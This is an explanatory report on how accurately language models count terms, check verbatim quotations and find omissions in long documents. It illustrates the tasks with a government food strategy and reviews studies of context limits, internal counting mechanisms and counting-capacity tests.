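# How reliably language models count terms, check quotations and detect omissions in long documents

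## The three tasks and what counts as an error

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and it writes by making such predictions one after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Advocacy groups, auditors and law firms now give these systems long documents and ask about the contents. Many of their requests, such as summarizing a chapter, can be answered in different ways, but three kinds of question have exact answers: how many times a term appears, whether a quotation matches the source word for word, and what the document leaves out.

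Suppose a government publishes a 300-page food strategy, after promising in a consultation paper that it would cover twelve topics, including school meals, fertiliser prices and allotments (small plots that people rent to grow vegetables). An advocacy group drafting a response asks a language model how often the term "food security" appears in the strategy, whether the five quotations in the group's draft are exact, and which of the twelve promised topics the strategy never mentions. The group will print the answers, and the ministry's press office will look for mistakes in them.

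### Why accepting a document is not the same as using it

Before a model can process the strategy, software splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, each often a word or part of a word. English has about 1.33 tokens per word, according to *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026). The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including the document, the question and the answer. According to the same paper, *War and Peace*, at about 753,000 tokens, fits into the million-token windows of several 2026 models but not the 200,000-token window of the older Claude Opus 4.5.

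The strategy is much shorter than that. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* equates 128,000 tokens with roughly 200 pages, so 300 pages would be about 192,000 tokens, which would fit easily in a million-token window. But a product may give the model less text than the model can accept. OpenAI says ChatGPT Enterprise places at most 110,000 tokens of uploaded text in the window, though it warns that its limits may change without notice. When a single file is longer, only its beginning goes in, and the rest goes into a search index, from which the software retrieves passages that look relevant. For the strategy, the model would get roughly pages 1 to 172 directly, and pages 173 to 300 would be left to the search. This works for a question like "what is the retirement policy?" but not for a total, which needs every occurrence. Users get no warning from the upload itself,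 since ChatGPT accepts text files of up to 2 million tokens, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*.

A model may make poor use of parts of a text even when the whole text is in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, says that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, which engineers call context rot. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports this effect in two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on texts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Both models made least use of evidence near the middle.

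Part of the reason probably lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model spreads a fixed total of weight over the tokens in its window. If the passage that matters has the score s\* and every other token j has the score s_j, the passage receives the share

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j \neq *} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the passage contributes 100 to the sum in the denominator. A thousand unrelated tokens that contribute 0.01 each leave it with 100 out of 110, or 91% of the weight. Four similar passages that contribute 80 each leave it with 100 out of 420, or 24%. Liu (2026) tested this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* by hiding one sentence, of the form "The secret code of the river is 4821", in up to 32,000 tokens of other text. When the other text was neutral filler, a small open model gave the right code at least 96% of the time. When it consisted of sentences of the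 same form, many of which gave the river a different code, the model was right 11% to 21% of the time. The models tested had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, and did one artificial task, so the percentages will not carry over to the systems an advocacy group would use. The pattern is still worrying for policy documents, which often state a target several times in slightly different versions.

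### Counting: the rules come first

An exact-match count is the number of times a fixed string appears in a text under stated matching rules. People tend to leave the rules unstated, but in the strategy, the choice of rules changes the count by more than a factor of two. Each row below also applies the rules in the rows above it.

| Rule | Adds | Count so far |
|---|---|---|
| Only "food security" in small letters, on one line, in the main text | 62 | 62 |
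| Ignore capitals ("Food Security" in headings, "Food security" at the start of a sentence) | 14 | 76 |
| Join phrases that run over the end of a line | 5 | 81 |
| Remove line-break hyphens ("food secu-" / "rity") | 4 | 85 |
| Include footnotes | 11 | 96 |
| Include tables | 8 | 104 |
| Include running headers (the title of chapter 6, "Food Security and Trade", heads all 40 of its pages) | 40 | 144 |

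Every number in the right-hand column is correct under its own rules. The group chooses 104 because a reader would count a footnote as something the government said but would not count a page header forty times. Someone else could reasonably choose 85. A model that returns 144 may have counted correctly under a rule nobody intended, but unless the rule is stated, no one can tell this from a miscount.

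Plurals affect the count for "food bank" much more than the count for "food security". The strategy uses "food bank" 18 times and "food banks" 23 times. An ordinary text search for "food bank" finds 41 matches because the plural contains the singular, while a whole-word search finds 18. A search for "food security" misses the related term "food insecurity", which does not contain that string.

The form of the file matters too. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of how models read documents, distinguishes extracted text, page images and the original PDF, because layout comes through differently in each. Extraction software may drop a footnote or leave a page header in the middle of a sentence, so the model and the group count in different texts. Nik Khah (2026) ran into this problem in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* while counting how often sentences from novels occur in the training text of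 two model families. The search missed copies with curly quotation marks or different line breaks, so Nik Khah treats the exact-match count as a minimum. An exact-match count in the strategy is a minimum only if page headers are excluded, because headers that repeat the term would inflate it.

A category count is the number of passages that fit a description, which requires a judgement on each passage. "How many passages deal with people's access to enough food?" covers passages that mention "hunger", "food insecurity" or "families who skip meals", and perhaps a paragraph on rural bus routes to supermarkets. Two careful readers might count 131 and 147 without either making a mistake. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) uses such questions to test models. The model has to classify each item in a long list, for example as spam or not spam, and then total the results. A wrong total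 can come from wrong classification or wrong addition, and the total alone doesn't show which. An exact-match count requires no classification once the rules are fixed, so ordinary search software can check it. A category count needs an agreed definition and some human reading before anyone can call a model's answer wrong.

### Quotations and omissions

A verbatim quotation consists of words that appear as one continuous string in the source after stated normalisation. Normalisation means removing differences that should not count, such as line breaks or curly quotation marks, before comparing the texts. The group's five quotations fare like this:

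1. The words match character for character. It passes.
2. It has straight quotation marks where the strategy has curly ones, and the strategy breaks the sentence over two lines. It fails a raw comparison and passes after normalisation.
3. It reads "the ministry will fund" where the strategy reads "the ministry may fund". It fails, and the changed word is the one that matters.
4. It leaves out a clause in the middle without marking the gap. Every word is in the strategy, but not as one string, so it fails.
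5. The words match exactly, but in the strategy they report what a farmers' union had asked for. It passes as verbatim, and the group would still be wrong to present it as government policy.

So three of the five quotations are verbatim, and one of those three is misleading. Normalisation matters more for longer quotations. Nik Khah found that searching for a 140-word paragraph from a novel typically returned no exact match, even though the collection held many copies of the book. Nik Khah therefore used sentences of 10 to 16 words.

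An omission is content that a text should contain, judged against a source or a list, but does not. The group has a list of twelve topics, of which the strategy covers nine and omits three (fertiliser prices, seed storage and allotments). If the group had asked only what was missing, without the list, nobody could say how many omissions there were to find.

String matching is not enough for this task either. The strategy contains the word "allotment", in "the allotment of funds to regions", but doesn't cover the topic of allotments. It never uses the phrase "school meals", but it covers the topic on page 231, with a promise of "lunches for pupils".

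### Measuring the errors

Suppose the model names four topics as missing: fertiliser prices, seed storage, school meals and the pay of seasonal workers. The first two are missing. School meals are on page 231 and seasonal pay is in a table on page 264, so these are false absences, reports that something is not in a document when it is. The model has also failed to report that allotments are missing.

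Recall is the share of the true items that a checker finds, here two of three, or 67%. Precision is the share of the reported items that are correct, here two of four, or 50%. The false alarm rate is the share of clean items that the checker wrongly flags, here two of the nine topics the strategy does cover, or 22%. Exact accuracy is the share of answers that are exactly right, here nine of twelve, or 75%. That figure overstates the reliability of what the group prints, because the group prints only the reported omissions and half of those are false.

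Some tests are stricter and give credit only for a perfect set. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can search about 120,000 tokens on 160 people and find the five who meet every condition in a query. Reading the text directly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol returned exactly the right five 58% of the time. Newer models are also better at avoiding false statements than at leaving nothing out. In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which tests models on long medical records, the top scores in late 2026 were 98.9% for accuracy and 64.8% for completeness. The answers of the best model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, were both complete and consistent with the record 43.9% of the time.

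Precision also depends on how common the problem is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built a checker for AI-drafted clinical notes that flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. If 30 notes in every 100 have an omission, about 80% of its flags will be right. If only 5 do, about 32% will be right.

For counts, the measure to distrust is the average error. Suppose the group has the model count five terms.

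| Term | True count | Model's count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| food security | 104 | 102 | 1.9% |
| smallholder | 50 | 51 | 2.0% |
| nutrition | 200 | 196 | 2.0% |
| irrigation | 150 | 153 | 2.0% |
| subsidy | 100 | 98 | 2.0% |

The model's five counts are off by 2% on average, but none is exactly right, so its exact accuracy is zero. Published tests would give these answers very different scores. *UNICBench* (2026), a counting test, includes among its measures a hit rate, the share of answers within a tolerance such as 10% of the true count. At that tolerance the model scores 100%. Bertsch and colleagues give partial credit equal to 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so an answer off by one earns 0.75 and an answer off by four earns 0.32. The five answers average 52% on that scale.

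The model's count of 102 is accurate enough if the group wants to print "about a hundred times", since the true count is 104. But if the previous strategy used the phrase 103 times and the group wants to report the change, the model's count would lead it to print that use fell when it actually rose.

### Why a zero is the hardest answer to check

A wrong positive claim is usually easy to expose. If the model lists "food security" on page 88, a reader can open that page and see that it isn't there. A claim that the strategy never mentions school meals is harder to check. One passage is enough to refute it, but confirming it requires reading all 300 pages and thinking of the other names school meals might go by. Undercounts are a milder version of the same problem. A reviewer could find the phrase at all 102 places the model listed and still not learn about the two it missed.

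A zero can also have several causes. The topic may be absent, or the document may use other words for it. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that accepts near matches as well as exact ones. In a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, exact search found nothing for 23 of 400 queries, and the looser search found nothing for only 9. The search may also have failed. Nik Khah points out that an index that is down returns nothing, which looks just like a zero. Nik Khah therefore began every batch of queries with a sentence known to be in the collection, the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and disregarded the results if that query returned zero. The group could do the same with a phrase from the strategy's last page.

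A report of an omission can also be wrong because nobody searched the whole text. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) state in *When Absence Is Evidence* that "not found" justifies "no" only if the evidence is complete for its own scope and that scope contains everything the question asks about. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". They gave three small models pairs of cases with the same question and facts but different coverage. With a plain prompt, the models answered "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the evidence did not cover the question. They did worst when only the type of source hinted that the evidence was partial, and none of them recognised the gap in more than a quarter of those cases. Similarly, if a chatbot has only pages 1 to 172 of the strategy in its window, "No mention of school meals" would be accurate for those pages but a false absence for the whole document.

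Fox and colleagues suggest that models detect omissions poorly because an omission leaves no text to point to, so asking whether anything is missing gives the model nothing to check. They gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one flawed, and measured how often the judges scored the flawed note lower, with 0.5 being chance. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Results improved but were still far from good when the system first listed the facts a note should contain and then looked for each one separately.

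Confirming that a fact is absent from a document is hard, even after someone has deliberately removed it. For their test, Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a chosen fact from a clinical note, and their checks accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or because the note no longer read naturally. Nearly a third of the facts in these notes appeared in more than one place, and a 300-page government strategy has far more places where a fact could appear. For each of the three topics it means to call missing, the group can ask for the closest passage in the strategy and read it. It can also have people read a random sample of the pages the search did not return (an elusion sample) to estimate what the search missed.

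## Studies of what happens inside a model when it counts

If a model reports 102 uses of "food security" where the strategy has 104, its answer doesn't show why the count is two short. Some researchers look for the cause inside the model, mostly using open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers (weights) that make the model run. Anyone can download such a model, record what it computes at each step and alter parts of it.

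A language model computes in a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's internal state. Each layer also has small units called attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens. There is evidence that a wrong total can arise in two ways. The model may never form the right total, or it may form it and then output a different number.

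### Counting records scattered through a passage

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, used a task similar to the advocacy group's. They inserted sentences such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" at random points in essays by the investor Paul Graham, then asked how many of these records the passage contained. They tested twelve groups of models with and without reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The passages held 1 to 20 records and ran from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. With 30 passages for each combination, the test produced 80,640 answers. An answer counted as correct only if the total was exactly right.

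Without reasoning, the models failed even on passages of 1,000 tokens, which is less than two pages. Median accuracy across the twelve groups was 100% with 3 records, 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. Reasoning raised each group's average over all totals and lengths by 28 to 63 percentage points. Four of the groups show the range:

| Model | Exact totals without reasoning | Exact totals with reasoning |
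|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 36% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 55% | 99% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 50% | 78% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 28% | 60% |

Accuracy still fell in longer passages, even with reasoning. With five records, reasoning raised the accuracy of the small model Gemma-4-E4B from 37% to 100% in passages of 1,000 tokens, but only from 33% to 43% in passages of 20,000. Shan and colleagues ran two larger models on passages of up to 100,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B with reasoning averaged 98% on the shorter passages and 73% once the longer ones were included. In one extreme case, counting a single record in 100,000 tokens, reasoning made Qwen3-32B less accurate. It was right 22 times out of 30 without reasoning and 14 times with it. Twelve of the reasoning runs hit the limit of 4,096 output tokens, and nine of those had started repeating phrases.

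### Without reasoning: every record at once

To see where the totals came from, Shan and colleagues opened two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on passages of about 10,000 tokens. Without reasoning, the model has to produce the number straight after the word "Total:". At that point certain attention heads spread their weight over nearly all the records at once. The researchers measured how evenly, using

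$$\text{coverage} = \frac{e^{H}}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \log p_j$$

where N is the number of records and p_j is record j's share of the weight that the head gives to records. A head that treats ten records equally has a coverage of 100%, and a head that looks at only one of the ten has a coverage of 10%. The selected heads averaged about 80% in both models. When the researchers switched these heads off, Qwen's answer moved by 55% of the true total on average, against 4% when they switched off randomly chosen heads. In Gemma the figures were 25% and 6%.

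The model gathers information from all the records, but the total it forms is imprecise. Shan and colleagues compared internal states at the answer position for neighbouring totals, such as 9 and 10. They measured how much the states varied among passages with the same total, relative to the gap between the states for one total and the next. This relative variation was about eight times as large for totals near 10 as for totals near 1, mainly because the gaps were smaller, so the states for 9 and 10 are much more alike than those for 1 and 2.

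They also tried a simple formula for this. Suppose the model reads off the true total N plus random noise that grows in proportion to N, with a standard deviation of σN, and then rounds. The answer is right when the noise is smaller than half a record, which has the probability

$$2\Phi\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma N}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, this gives 90% for 3 records, 38% for 10 and 20% for 20. The measured medians of 100%, 30% and 0% fall more steeply. The formula's predictions for totals left out of the fitting were typically off by 15 percentage points, so it is a rough description at best.

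### With reasoning: a list and a running state

In reasoning mode, the models wrote out the records one by one, and their attention changed. Just before they wrote each record, certain heads put most of their attention weight on the next record in the passage. In one example with ten records, a single head gave the next record 92%, 89% and 90% of the total weight it put on records at three successive steps.

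Shan and colleagues then interfered with the process at three points. First, they switched off the heads that find the next record. This raised the error rate on the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 when they switched off random heads.

Second, they tested whether the model keeps track of its place, using lists without item numbers so that it could not just read the last number. They copied the model's internal state at one item onto the item before it, for example from the sixth onto the fifth. If the state tracks progress, the model should then skip the sixth item and continue with the seventh. It did so in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma. When the researchers put back the fifth item's own state as a control, the model skipped ahead in 0 trials with Qwen and 2 with Gemma. However, the copied state also contains the city's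 name, so it may mark a place in the passage as much as a number.

Third, they kept the finished list and blanked out the records in the passage. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they blanked out the list instead, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%. These models therefore take the total almost entirely from their own list when they answer, so a record missing from the list will usually be missing from the total.

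In this study, a simple classifier could tell which item Qwen had reached 98% of the time from the list Qwen wrote while reasoning, but only 46% of the time from the records in the passage without reasoning. The researchers limited this comparison to passages where the list was correct, complete and numbered in one format, and the visible numbers may have helped the classifier. Without that selection, the classifier's accuracy with reasoning was 59% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma, against 46% and 40% without it. Accuracy was still higher with reasoning, but the difference for Qwen was much smaller than in the selected passages.

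Writing out a list seems to matter more than the reasoning setting. With reasoning mode off, the researchers told both models to write each record as a bullet point and then give the total. Qwen produced a perfect list and total for 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma did so for 229. These passages had at most ten records.

### Why small misses add up

Listing the records breaks one hard step into many easy ones, but every step has to succeed. Call the chance of missing any one record γ. The chance of catching the first record is 1 − γ. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of catching the first two is (1 − γ)(1 − γ), and the chance of catching all N is

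$$P(\text{exact total}) = (1-\gamma)^N$$

If a model misses one mention in every 200 (γ = 0.5%), its chance of counting 100 mentions (N = 100) correctly is 0.995^100, or about 61%. It would therefore get the total wrong about four times in ten.

| Chance of missing one mention | 10 mentions | 20 mentions | 100 mentions | 200 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
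| 2% | 82% | 67% | 13% | 2% |

To have a 95% chance of getting the exact total for the 104 uses of "food security" in the strategy, a model would need a γ of about 0.05%, or one miss in 2,000 mentions.

The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. In a real document they probably cluster, for instance when a garbled table hides ten mentions together. If γ is 0.5% for each of 100 mentions, the chance of catching them all can be anywhere from 50% to 99.5%, depending on how the misses are linked. Clustering makes exact totals more common than the formula predicts, but it also makes the wrong totals further off. The formula also leaves out errors that cancel, such as when one mention is missed and another is counted twice.

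Shan and colleagues fitted a version of the formula with one extra term for failures unrelated to the number of records. It closely predicted median accuracy with reasoning, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points on totals they had left out of the fitting. But those totals went no higher than 20, so the table's figures for 100 and 200 are extrapolations. Shan and colleagues also inferred γ from final answers, so it covers every kind of failure that grows with the number of records, including ones unrelated to finding them.

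In most model groups, γ rose roughly in proportion to the length of the passage, but this pattern predicted accuracy on longer texts poorly. When the researchers fitted it on passages of up to 20,000 tokens and used it to predict accuracy at 25,000 to 100,000 tokens, the typical error was 44 points for Qwen3-32B and 18 for Gemma-4-31B. A group that tests a model on one chapter of a strategy therefore can't safely assume the same miss rate for the whole document.

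### Is tokenisation to blame?

The popular explanation for bad counting is tokenisation. A model receives "strawberry" as one or a few tokens rather than ten letters, so people conclude that it can't detect the three r's. If that were the main cause, models should count better when given single letters and worse when items break into more tokens.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested the first prediction on 2024 models. They asked questions about 500 English words, such as how often a given letter occurs. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 82% of the time, and eight open-weight models scored between 27% and 61%. When Xu and Ma forced the tokeniser to split each word into single letters, accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

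Xu and Ma also gave the models film reviews one letter at a time and asked whether each was positive. Accuracy dropped only a little, so the models could evidently read spelled-out text, although it didn't help them count. This partly answers the possible objection that the test was unfair to the tokenisation theory because the models' training data rarely contained spelled-out words.

What did help was reasoning, which brought GPT-4o close to 100%. Extra training helped only narrowly. After training on letter counts, Llama 3 rose from 35% to 70% on that task but fell from 75% to 64% on the length of words and from 58% to 35% on the number of different letters. (Models trained for programming solved the tasks when told to write code.)

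The second prediction fails too, at least for short lists. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open-weight models how many items a list of 3 to 15 contained. Some lists consisted of common words, and others of random strings with about four times as many tokens per item. All seven models were more accurate on the random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 70% on common words and 92% on random strings. Random strings are easier to tell apart than common words, so the result doesn't show that extra tokens are harmless.

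In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Two models answered 8 and one answered 14, every time. Each word was exactly one token, so tokenisation does not explain these errors.

Tokenisation may still make letter counting harder, but it is a poor explanation for errors in counting words and phrases, which is what an advocacy group does. Spacing out the letters of a term is therefore unlikely to make the count more accurate.

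### A right count inside and a wrong number outside

Researchers can test whether a model holds a count internally by fitting a probe, a simple formula that predicts the true count from the model's internal state. When the seven models in Ait Hou and colleagues' study gave a wrong answer on lists of common words, a probe still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% by chance. The effect isn't limited to small models, as the largest had 72 billion parameters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for letters in words. Models of 2 to 9 billion parameters answered correctly at close to the rate of random guessing, although their early and middle layers held usable information about the letters.

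Venkatesh found that in the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, a processing block in the fourteenth of sixteen layers pushed the answer to 8, whether the list had eight words or fifteen. Removing the block changed some of the wrong answers but corrected none, so the block was only part of the problem. Adding commas between the apples fixed the count in two of the three failing models, and the smallest model counted ten 1s correctly but not ten apples. Venkatesh analysed only one prompt for each condition, so these details may not hold more widely.

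Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, offers a geometric explanation for miscounting. In Qwen3-8B, the internal numbers change steadily with the count, but in a direction almost at right angles to the directions that make the model output a digit. Retraining only the part of the model that scores nine digits raised accuracy from 14% to 61% when the model had to choose among those digits, but accuracy fell to 0% when it could write freely. Retraining part of the attention mechanism instead raised accuracy in free writing from 7% to 83%. Users of a commercial chatbot can't make either change.

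One repair would not suit every model. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B was always right on lists of 10 common words but only 5% of the time on lists of 11, where it usually answered 12. Llama models tended to undercount. A late-layer adjustment that corrected 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen2.5-32B corrected about 5% in Gemma 2 27B, which made the same kind of error. Even in Qwen, it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. Because models err differently, an auditor can't use one model's usual undercount to correct another model's totals.

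The evidence from probes is open to dispute. A longer list also makes a longer prompt, so a probe may partly be measuring position in the text. When Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items, it was never right on lists of 11 to 15 and kept predicting about 10. The count that a probe detects may also have no effect on the model's answer. When Shan and colleagues pushed internal states in the direction that their probe associated with higher counts, Gemma's answers never changed and Qwen's mostly went down.

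Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, argue that models don't form a proper count when they answer directly, without reasoning. They showed seven models 20 to 60 letters, one per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. Without reasoning, the models mostly did no better than an uninformed guess and relied heavily on the last few letters. With reasoning, they gave every position about equal weight, and in the examples the researchers inspected, they went back over the letters and wrote down intermediate counts. After ten games with feedback on each answer, the models answering directly had become more confident and less accurate.

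The two accounts may both be right, for different texts. The strongest probe results come from short, compact lists. Xue and colleagues used longer sequences, and Shan and colleagues scattered records through pages of other text, where the internal total was already blurred at 10. A 300-page strategy is much more like these longer texts. Whichever account applies, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% when Ait Hou and colleagues made three of their models write out the items before giving the number.

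### How far these results reach

None of these experiments examined the internal workings of the large commercial models that an advocacy group would probably use. Xu and Ma tested GPT-4o only through its answers, and Shan and colleagues traced the full mechanism in only two models, both among the smaller ones they tested. A larger model may list records in the same way with a far lower γ, or it may do something else. Only tests of its answers can show how often it is wrong.

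The texts Shan and colleagues used were also easier to count in than a policy document. Their records all followed one sentence pattern and were unrelated to the surrounding essays. The strategy mixes "food security" with "food insecurity", page headers and tables, and it has five times as many mentions as their longest list. Their work suggests that users can check a count without access to the model's internals by asking the model to list every mention before it gives the total, then comparing that list with the document.

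## Controlled tests of counting

Anyone can give a commercial model a text with a known count and check the answer. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) describes the widest test of this kind, run at Stanford University, in which 205 models were given a row of identical letters to count. The figures below come from the paper's November 2026 version.

### Counting identical letters

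Dai and Fan asked models how many times "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a". A standing instruction told the model to reply with only a number. They switched off all tools, so no model could run a program to count. They started with one letter and added one at a time, asking once at each length and marking a reply correct only if the number was exact. A scan could go up to 3,000 letters, but it stopped once the model clearly could no longer count correctly.

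A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it returns the exact count more often than not. The length at its first mistake would be a poor substitute, because models often slip once and recover. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model was right again at some greater length. (There are more measurements than models because many models ran both with and without reasoning.) The researchers therefore looked for the point that best separates a stretch of mostly right answers from a stretch of mostly wrong ones. If a scan covers n lengths, the fit of a cut after the first k is

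$$\ell(k) = c_1 \ln p_1 + (k-c_1)\ln(1-p_1) + c_2 \ln p_2 + (n-k-c_2)\ln(1-p_2)$$

where c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of right answers before and after the cut, and p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k) are the accuracy rates on each side. The capacity is the k with the best fit, provided p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it.

Suppose a scan covers 60 lengths, and the model is right at 38 of the first 40 and at 3 of the last 20. A cut at 40 gives a log-likelihood of about −16.4, while a single accuracy rate for the whole scan, 41 out of 60, gives −37.5. The cut must improve the log-likelihood by more than ln n, which is 4.1 here, and it improves it by 21. If no other cut fits better, the capacity is 40. Lucky guessing is very unlikely to produce such a result. A model that always guessed among four numbers around the true one would have less than one chance in 1,000 of being right at more than half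 of 49 lengths.

The median capacity was 50 letters, and the highest was 627, from Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. The median model failed at 0.045% of its context window. Across all the measurements, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a span one tenth as long as the capacity. Claude Fable 5, for example, was right at nearly every length up to its capacity of 317 letters, and in repeated scans its accuracy fell from 80% to 20% between about 313 and 345 letters.

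| Model (release year) | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 580 | 627 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | 12 | at least 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6-sol (2026) | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 54 | 51 |

"At least" means that the model ran out of output tokens before it clearly lost count. The test did not include Claude Fable 5.2, the newer version of Claude Fable 5.

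Newer models do not always count better. Claude Opus 4.6 had a capacity of about 620, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, about 157. Across all the models, the median capacity was 35 for those released in 2023 (only four models), 27 for 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026, while the median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Two scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

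### Wrong answers that look exact

Many wrong answers were off by one to five. Others were off by a round amount, most often 100 too many, 100 too few or 50 too few. When the errors were larger, the models tended to give round numbers whatever the true count was.

The missing hundred is clearest in Gemini 3.7 Flash, where 32 of the 47 errors beyond the model's capacity were exactly 100 too low. To test whether the model was losing the hundred while writing out a multi-digit number, Dai and Fan asked for the answer in English words and then as separate digits. The same error made up 31 of 62 wrong answers in words and 42 of 58 in separate digits. When they asked for only the last digit, the model was right 233 times out of 240, on rows of up to 479 letters. It was therefore still tracking the units after it had lost a hundred. The model reasons before it answers, so the slip may happen in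 the reasoning text.

An auditor can't spot a counting error from the reply alone, because a reply of 197 looks as plausible as the true count of 297.

The choice of symbols also affects how far a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. The same change cut the capacity of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning from 370 to 42. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models explained 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and the symbols explained 6%. The rest came from particular pairings of model and symbols, and from noise. So a model that counts better than another in one format will usually do so in other formats, but its own capacity may vary severalfold between them.

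### The limit on copying, and the count inside the model

Dai and Fan tested whether models can follow a row of letters and only get the adding wrong. They gave two models the same kind of row and told them to copy it exactly into a tool that records text, which requires no counting. Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a counting capacity of 352, copied correctly up to 420 letters. Beyond that it left out blocks, so its copies were 50 to 200 letters short. Claude Sonnet 5, with a capacity of 89, copied correctly up to 448 letters and then repeated itself, adding as many as 475 extra letters. Both models could copy longer rows than they could count, but their copying also failed at a few hundred letters. A model that retypes a long repetitive list before passing it to a counting program may therefore give the program the wrong list.

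The researchers also examined the internal states of six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. As in the studies in the previous section, they could predict the count from these states with a probe. The probe was most accurate in the early layers, where its rounded prediction matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time. By the last layer, the match rate had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points.

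Beyond each model's capacity, the number that the probe read from the early layers kept rising with the true count, but more slowly. In the last layer of all six models, the probe's reading fell as the true count rose. No layer still held the exact count, only a rough indication of size, so a better way of reading out the model's internal state would not recover the exact total. On short lists, by contrast, the right count was often present inside a model that gave a wrong answer.

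Dai and Fan also tested whether the models use this internal count. Changing the count-related part of the state at the end of the prompt did not change the answer. Shifting it at every letter, from the middle layers onward, changed the answer in three of the six models. They then replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve letters with states from a row of a different length and let the model continue reading. If those states carry a running total, the model should continue from the other row's total. It continued from exactly that total in 10 of 13 cases with gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 with Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 with gpt-oss-120b. Swaps between rows of equal length changed nothing.

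### Why reasoning helps with prose and not with identical letters

In the experiments by Shan and colleagues, reasoning raised accuracy on scattered records by 28 to 63 points. But when Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero. The typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen models had run out of output tokens, and when the researchers retested them with four times as many, the median change rose from zero to one letter.

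The researchers then used a language model to help sort the reasoning text behind 697 wrong answers. In 434 cases, the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. In 247, the model had written out its own row of letters or numbered list and reported where it ended, which was a round number in 125 cases. One model's list reached 1,000 before the model wrote that it still needed to count the actual text. Correct answers could also be unsupported by the visible reasoning. A model that correctly answered 198 had abandoned its tally at 93 and then written "I'll settle on 198 as my count." Reasoning text is an imperfect record of what a model computes, and some companies show only a summary of it.

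Dai and Fan explain this by the difficulty of keeping one's place. Suppose a model is counting 200 identical letters and writes "57" partway along. Nothing distinguishes the 57th letter from the ones next to it, so the model can't use its note to find where it was. If it loses its place, it has to start again.

Other long tasks don't have this problem. Claude Sonnet 5, with its capacity of 89, could follow a chain of words, each pointing to the next, for 299 links. It also kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions, the longest list tested. Every line in those tasks differs from its neighbours, so the model can write down where it is and find the spot again.

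Mentions in prose work the same way. A model can note "page 12, food security in coastal districts" and "page 47, food security and school budgets", and each note identifies one passage. The 104 mentions of "food security" in the advocacy group's strategy are much more like Shan and colleagues' scattered records than a row of letters, so a capacity of 50 doesn't mean that a model will lose count after the fiftieth mention.

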